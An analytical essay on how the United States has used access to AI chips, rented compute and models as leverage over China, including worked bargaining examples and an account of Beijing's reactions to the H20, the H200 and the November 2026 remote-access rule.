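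In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a coalition of democracies take the lead in powerful AI and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. He wanted the coalition to offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy, so that eventually its adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology.

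This plan would increase leverage in both ways Clayton and colleagues describe. Sharing the benefits raises the value of access, and blocking chips lowers the value of refusing. In the first worked example, a country that could not hedge would accept only if q were below 0.625. If chip controls cut the value of refusing from 50 to 30, it would accept if q were below 0.875. Chip controls could therefore lead even a distrustful government to accept, if it cared only about economic benefits. But the coalition would also be seeking military superiority, and a rival might give up a great deal to avoid depending on the coalition, much as Mao accepted a Soviet research reactor but still wanted his own bomb.

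*The Hopium Wars*, an essay replying to Amodei, argues that the strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will race too and that both sides will neglect safety. This is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence about how Chinese leaders make such decisions. Bresnick writes that Beijing identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, so China would probably race to some extent whatever the democracies offered.

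Dennis and colleagues consider a broader set of options, including subsidized compute, cheaper access to models, open models and a share of AI companies' profits. Most are meant for poorer countries. They recognize that a recipient country might come to rely on foreign models for its economy and public services, and the supplier could then threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopted certain policies. They also describe a cruder method, in which a powerful state restricts technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then relaxes the restrictions in return for concessions.

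One suggestion is that if the United States gained a very dominant position in AI, it might offer competitors such as China limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. Because Washington could withdraw these benefits, they would do little to reassure a government worried about American dominance, though it might still accept them if they were useful in the meantime.

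Some American analysts favor renting compute to China because Washington could end the rental. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that sold chips are "gone forever", while each renewal of a cloud contract "becomes a negotiation opportunity". Buyers replace chips only every three or four years, so a seller has fewer chances to bargain. But ending a rental would not erase models Chinese companies had already trained.

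Tan wrote in May 2026, when US law still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips remotely, that Washington could use a cloud cutoff to slow Chinese AI quickly, but only once. Washington could threaten a cutoff at every renewal, as RAND hopes, as long as the threat works without being carried out. But each threat gives China another reason to invest in its own chips, so the leverage shrinks even if access never ends.

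Tan also explains that the option to rent compute abroad can weaken the leverage from chip sales, because Chinese companies then have less need to buy American chips. Closing off rentals would therefore strengthen Washington's bargaining position over chip licenses. It might also deprive American intelligence agencies of a source of information. Cloud providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run, and US law lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. A Chinese company might reasonably avoid an American cloud for this reason, even if it were certain that access would never end.

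Analysts disagree about whether restrictions speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capability. Bresnick replies in effect that the incentive is already about as strong as it can get, because Beijing knows that Washington could restrict chips at any time and a temporary pause does not change that expectation. If Bresnick is right, Beijing's estimate of q is already high, and generous offers will do little to lower it.

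Supporters of renting have to persuade Washington that access would be easy to cut off, and they make this argument in published articles. Chinese officials can read those articles and learn that leverage is one purpose of the offer.

### Making an offer credible

A supplier that wanted to reassure China could give it something the supplier couldn't take back, such as chips or an open-weight model. The supplier could no longer threaten to cut off what had already arrived, but it would also lose the ability to stop misuse. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology with a country that is behind could encourage that country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided, by improving its chance of winning.

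Giving away an older generation of technology is safer for the supplier, as Moscow found when it sent China missiles that Soviet forces had retired. This works less well with a country whose AI models are only months behind the supplier's, because it probably already has something as good as the older model. A newer model would be useful to China, but it would also help China catch up.

A supplier that the buyer distrusts may have to offer training to gain any leverage, even though training reduces how much it can gain. In the worked example, training reduces the supplier's leverage over a hedging country from 50 to 30. But if the country puts q at 0.8, hedging without training is worth 45 and the country refuses, which leaves the supplier with no leverage. With training, hedging is worth 61 and the country accepts.

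American officials have long understood that training gives away know-how. In 1976 a Defense Department study known as the Bucy Report argued that the knowledge of how to design and make a product needed more protection than the product itself. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the foreign technology it obtained. Chinese companies have been much better at this, so training them would probably transfer more capability than training Soviet factories would have.

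Buying from several suppliers can help a great deal without any transfer of know-how. In a later version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country's power rises very steeply as it approaches control of the whole supply. Under a standard economic assumption about how buyers switch between suppliers, losing a supplier that provides a share s of some input multiplies the cost of that input by:

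(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's. If σ is 3, losing a supplier with half the market raises the cost by about 41 percent. Losing one with 90 percent roughly triples it, and losing one with 99 percent multiplies it by ten. A buyer that cut its dependence on a supplier from 99 percent to 90 percent would therefore avoid most of the damage from a cutoff.

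The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand to meet demand, which is doubtful for advanced chips. The suppliers also have to be politically independent of one another, so China's best second supplier is usually a Chinese company. Three American cloud companies count as one supplier if the same government can order them all to stop. A data center in Malaysia full of American chips may not be much safer because, as Tan notes, the US government could attach conditions to exporting those chips.

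Another possibility is to let a third party control access. Dennis and colleagues mention a shared pool of compute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores how control over compute could support arrangements like the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international body could also hold a copy of a model and release it if the supplier cut off access without good cause.

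Such a body would have to be able to resist its strongest member. Frieden describes the institutions the United States built after 1945 as commitments not to exploit its position too far, but adds that the Trump administration appears to think the system does not serve American interests well enough. Such a commitment lasts only while the powerful state finds it useful. Releasing a stored model would also give China the capability during a serious quarrel, when the supplier would least want China to have it.

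Most of these remedies make the offer safer by improving the buyer's fallback, which usually also makes the buyer more capable. Money is a partial exception, because the supplier could deposit a sum with a neutral party that would go to the buyer if the supplier ended access early. In the worked example, a country that hedges without training ends up with 35 in the worst case. A payment of 15 would raise that to 50, the same as it would get by refusing, without the supplier handing over any technology. Chinese leaders asked Moscow for similar compensation in 1964.

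A deposit would work best against a supplier that wanted to end access for commercial reasons or out of irritation. It would not protect the buyer from a supplier that kept access open but threatened to end it to extract concessions, unless the two sides could agree on what counted as a threat. A government that believed its security was at stake would probably cut off access anyway and treat the lost deposit as a minor expense.

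## How China has responded to American chips, cloud services and models

Since 2022 the United States has cut off Chinese access to AI technology, restored some of it and then cut off more. Chinese officials and companies have had to respond each time, usually with a lot of money at stake, so their actions are better evidence of their views than speeches about self-reliance.

### Withdrawals from 2022 to 2026

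The closest counterpart to the 1960 recall came on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export controls that restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. From 12 October, "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, also needed a license to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. Two American toolmakers, Lam Research and KLA, pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of flash memory. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and many of them had to choose between their job and their citizenship.

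As at Lanzhou, engineers left within days while the plants still needed them. But Khrushchev had recalled everyone, from every sector, after a quarrel between allies. The American government targeted only a few kinds of advanced plant and said openly that it wanted to slow China's military technology. The American companies would have preferred to stay. China's government complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main chip was far more advanced than those to which American officials had hoped to limit China. SMIC, which made the chip, relied heavily on foreign machines it already owned and on staff who knew how to run them, much as the Lanzhou plant had.

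The next withdrawal did much less damage. In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China, which it had never officially served, that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.AI) were offering free usage and help with switching to their own models. Microsoft's cloud service in China, which a local partner operates, kept selling OpenAI's models to businesses. The Chinese state had little to complain about, because it had already turned down this kind of access for ordinary users. Since August 2023 it had required companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public, and it had not approved ChatGPT. Censorship is enough to explain that decision.

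In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licenses to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and check billions of transistors, and Chinese products could replace only part of it. Washington lifted the requirement in early July, after China agreed in trade talks to approve more exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers badly needed. On 14 July China's market regulator approved Synopsys's purchase of another software company, Ansys, on conditions that included honoring contracts with Chinese customers. Beijing had used its control over rare earth exports to regain access to the software and then sought some assurance of continued supply, although a promise from Synopsys could not bind the American government.

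Anthropic had never allowed customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China, so a Chinese company could no longer get access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

In June 2026 the US government cut off its allies' access to new American models too. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It believed that officials had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, and *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) gives a similar reason. Two weeks later the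 government let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted partners" (CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026)). By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users.

Chinese companies lost little, since Anthropic already refused to serve them. The order mainly affected Americans and customers in allied countries, who had done nothing to provoke it. In that respect it resembles the Soviet withdrawal more than any measure aimed at China does. It showed that a friendly country's customers could lose access to an online model three days after its release. But Chinese officials had by then been discouraging purchases of American AI chips for almost two years, so the order cannot have caused their reluctance.

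### The H20: banned, restored and unwanted

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its chip export rules in October 2023. To stay within the limits, Nvidia greatly reduced the chip's calculating speed but kept the fast memory that makes a chip good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and orders. On 14 July it announced that Washington had promised to grant the licenses.

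The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC. He said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". The stack includes CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use.

Lutnick was describing a danger other than a cutoff. An H20 keeps working after delivery, but engineers who write their programs for Nvidia chips are not improving the software for Huawei's. Huawei then has fewer customers and a worse product, so buyers are likely to choose Nvidia again. This kind of sale weakens the buyer's bargaining position by making its fallback worse. Lutnick's remarks confirmed the suspicions of any Chinese official who thought this was the purpose of the offer.

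On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or "kill switch", and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

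The suspicion had some basis. Congress was considering a bill that would require exporters to be able to verify a chip's location, and two weeks after the summons Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Hiding a tracker in a shipment is very different from building a kill switch into a chip, but a government that uses such trackers might also want kill switches.

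In August, according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials asked companies why they were buying H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, and discouraged purchases most strongly for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark, which some senior leaders found insulting, had contributed to the new guidance. In September it reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter in which Washington banned them, and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when it could again get licenses.

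Lutnick's remark probably strengthened an existing policy rather than causing the collapse in sales by itself. Bloomberg had reported as early as September 2024 that regulators were quietly discouraging companies from buying the H20, though companies mostly kept buying it. By the summer of 2025 officials were applying much more pressure, and the remark gave those who wanted to restrict Nvidia an argument that their colleagues would have found hard to answer.

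### The H200 and the warehouses in Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip has more than six times the H20's rated processing power, though Nvidia's newest chips were better. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications individually, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) recounts. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

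The H200 was a much better chip than the H20, but Beijing still hesitated to accept it. Reuters reported in December that Chinese officials were considering whether to make buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with every H200. In January it reported that customs officers had told import agents the H200 could not enter the country.

The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived only in August, and Beijing licensed each import separately. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

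American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had no obvious reason to stop those chips from crossing to the mainland. Beijing was thus holding back nearly as many chips as Huawei was expected to make of its newest models in all of 2026. It did this to protect a domestic alternative, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) and *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Caixin, 2026) report that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no revenue from the chips. Nvidia may have seen no point in sending more when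 hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong, but Washington could also have influenced the decision.

### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

While Beijing was rationing American chips at home, Chinese companies rented them abroad. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Renting let Chinese developers use American chips they could not legally import, sometimes including ones better than the H200.

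On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. BIS (2026) said its new rule brought the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

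BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. It set the threshold at 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of these chips, which is far too few to train a leading model but enough to serve a modest number of users. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

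The rule also covers chips that have already been sold. A data center that bought chips for another purpose may need a license if it later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centers that already had large Chinese customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to keep serving them. The US government separately required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

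The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until 2027. Part of that delay was because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. These accounts come from anonymous sources who might want to exaggerate the damage or excuse a late product, but doubling the time between releases would seriously hurt a company that competes by following the leaders closely.

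Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson used that phrase to condemn the rule. The commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The government was thus publicly defending its companies' ability to rent American chips abroad while keeping H200s out of the country. Condemning an American restriction is easy for a ministry, so the protest is weak evidence of how much officials valued the rentals. Their earlier tolerance of the rentals is stronger evidence, because they had told companies to stop buying particular Nvidia chips and could have told them to stop renting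 as well.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

The Chinese chips that Beijing is protecting have improved slowly. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that repeated technical failures had forced it to return to Nvidia's chips for training and use Huawei's only for inference, the easier work of running a finished model. That month DeepSeek said it had adopted a number format suited to Chinese chips that would soon be available. By December 2026, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial volume of user requests to its V4.1 Flash model.

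This is hedging, and it delayed DeepSeek. The division of labor also means that Huawei has so far protected Chinese developers more against a sudden interruption than against a slow decline. If a company lost American compute but could run its existing models on Huawei chips, its customers would notice nothing at first. The effect would appear later, when its next model was late or weaker, much as the steel plants that had Soviet machines but no training took years to fall behind.

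### Did the summits produce an offer?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. After the September summit, the two governments published almost identical descriptions of their agreement on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both said they would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House claimed the two sides had also agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". The Chinese text still used "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

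CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the unresolved questions. Neither mentions an offer of models or compute. China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)), but it was responding to an offer of talks rather than AI access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The rule on rented compute followed five days later. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

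A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that an earlier version of Mythos had found many unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander think that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they advise keeping it out of the official talks because it has become "politically radioactive" in Washington.

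A think tank is not the government, but a Chinese one would be unlikely to make such a request against official wishes. At least some people close to policy were willing to depend on an American online model for a limited purpose. They also had good reason to ask. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of a powerful model that the country could not use. No one knows whether Beijing would have let banks or power companies run an American model on their own code, which would have revealed their weaknesses to the supplier.

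The H20 and H200 chips are therefore the closest thing to a test of how Beijing responds to an American offer. In both cases it said little in public, discouraged or rationed purchases, and let companies buy a limited number.

### Companies took the access they could get

Chinese companies behaved differently from their government. They kept buying the H20 through the first official warnings in 2024, and they rented chips in Southeast Asia. When the best American models were closed to them, some found ways around the ban. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. According to Fudan University, the White House later alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly based in China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes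 these as tactics Chinese developers had long relied on.

| Form of access | What Chinese officials did | What Chinese companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips at home | Discouraged the H20, then rationed the H200 | Ordered them whenever they could |
| Rented compute abroad | Tolerated it and protested when Washington restricted it | Used it to train leading models |
| American online models | Did not approve ChatGPT for the public | Used them through resellers and, Anthropic alleges, false accounts |
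| Chip-design software | Traded rare-earth exports for its return | Went back to using it |

Chinese companies and the government respond differently because they bear different risks. If Moonshot rents American chips and loses them after a year, it will still have a year's worth of models and customers, while a rival that waited for Huawei may have gone out of business. Renting American chips also hurts China's chip industry, which loses Moonshot as a customer, but Moonshot doesn't bear that harm. A government has reason to consider it, and can spread the cost of preventing it over the whole economy. Company behavior is therefore poor evidence of what the state fears, and official discouragement does not show that Chinese engineers distrust American technology.

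A foreign supplier could find plenty of willing Chinese customers and still fail to sell to them. The ten companies that Washington approved to buy the H200 wanted far more chips than Beijing let in.

### Four explanations for official reluctance

Officials could have held back because they remembered 1960, expected more American cutoffs after the recent ones, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or feared backdoors. Any of these motives would make an official wary of Nvidia, but each would lead to a different pattern.

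| Explanation | What officials should avoid most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of 1960 | Any access that a supplier can end, even a friendly supplier | Tolerating rented compute; little concern before the recent cutoffs |
| Recent cutoffs | Suppliers that Washington controls or can pressure | Refusing chips that would keep working after a cutoff |
| Protection of chipmakers | Imports that a Chinese company can partly replace | Blocking imports that no Chinese company can replace |
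| Fear of backdoors | Foreign chips in government and other sensitive systems | Admitting the same chips to important companies without a known fix |

The timing counts heavily against memory of 1960 as the main cause of the change in policy. Before October 2022, Chinese companies trained their AI models almost entirely on Nvidia chips, and officials let them. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, put its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips at 95 percent before the US export controls. Officials could have remembered the Soviet withdrawal as well in 2020 as in 2025, so that memory cannot explain why policy changed in between. It could still explain why the response to the recent cutoffs was so strong, if officials saw them as a repeat of 1960, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

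Recent cutoffs fit the dates much better. The first reported guidance against the H20 came after two rounds of American controls, and the pressure grew after Washington banned the chip and then allowed its sale again within three months. Chinese commentators in the summer of 2026 expected still tighter restrictions, according to Asia Times (2026), and these came that autumn. But fear of a cutoff does not by itself explain why Beijing refused chips. A country that expects its supplier to stop selling should stockpile durable goods, as Chinese chipmakers did with foreign machinery. In the first half of 2024 China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines, and Beijing did nothing to prevent these purchases.

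China's different treatment of chipmaking machinery and AI chips is easier to explain as protection of domestic industry. No Chinese company could replace ASML's better machines, and every machine that arrived helped China make its own chips. Chinese products could not replace American chip-design software either, and Beijing bargained to get it back. But Huawei could offer an alternative to Nvidia's H20, with chips that already matched or beat it in raw speed, though not in memory. The idea of requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips for each H200 also makes sense only as protection, because buying a Huawei chip as well would not remove a backdoor from an Nvidia one.

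Rented compute is the easiest form of chip access to take away, so if Beijing had been guided mainly by the Soviet withdrawal or by recent cutoffs, it should have objected to renting before it objected to chips that China would own. Instead, it objected first to the chips it would own. A wish to protect Chinese industry explains this better, since a data center in Johor, Malaysia, was never likely to buy from Huawei, and the models that Chinese companies trained there competed with American ones. Fear of backdoors also fits, because a remote shutdown in Johor would not stop a computer inside a Chinese ministry.

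This contrast weakens the case for fear of revocation but does not disprove it, because there are other possible explanations. Officials control imports directly, but to stop rentals they would have had to supervise many private contracts. They may also have judged that a trained model was worth the risk of losing access to the chips, since a company can copy the model home.

Fear of backdoors best explains why officials discouraged the H20 most strongly in government work and, as Reuters reported in November 2025, told data centers built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. It explains much less well why they admitted the H200. If they believed that Nvidia could switch off its chips remotely, they took a risk by admitting tens of thousands of them for companies whose services hundreds of millions of people use. Officials may have inspected the H200 and found nothing, but they have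 not said so. They also raised the security concern two weeks after Lutnick's remark, which suggests that it was partly a respectable reason for a decision they wanted to make anyway, as the test-ban talks had been for Khrushchev in 1959.

On this evidence, protection of Chinese chipmakers is the best single explanation for the official treatment of Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't explain why Beijing cares so much about those companies. A government that wanted only profits and jobs would be unlikely to deny 600,000 chips to its AI developers, which are also Chinese companies and are currently more competitive abroad. The policy makes more sense if officials think China will need its own chips when the United States refuses to sell. The two explanations are compatible, since recent cutoffs give officials a reason to protect the chip industry, and that protection determines which imports they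 block.

Bargaining may also have played a part. China turned away the H20 in the autumn of 2025, and that December Washington offered it the H200, which is six times as powerful. Nvidia had lost its Chinese market and had a strong reason to lobby for a better offer. Chinese officials could have concluded that refusing the H20 would get them a better chip, although they later rationed the H200, which shows that they wanted more than that.

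For AI models, the Chinese government's control over what chatbots may tell the public about politics and history probably matters more than all four explanations. An American company would have to accept that control before it could openly offer a chatbot in China, even if no supplier could ever withdraw the model.

No case since 2022 cleanly separates the effect of the memory of 1960 on Chinese attitudes from that of recent cutoffs, because no country friendly to China has had a leading AI model or an advanced chip to offer. Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers come closest, but Washington can put pressure on all of them, so a Chinese buyer would worry about them even without the memory of 1960.
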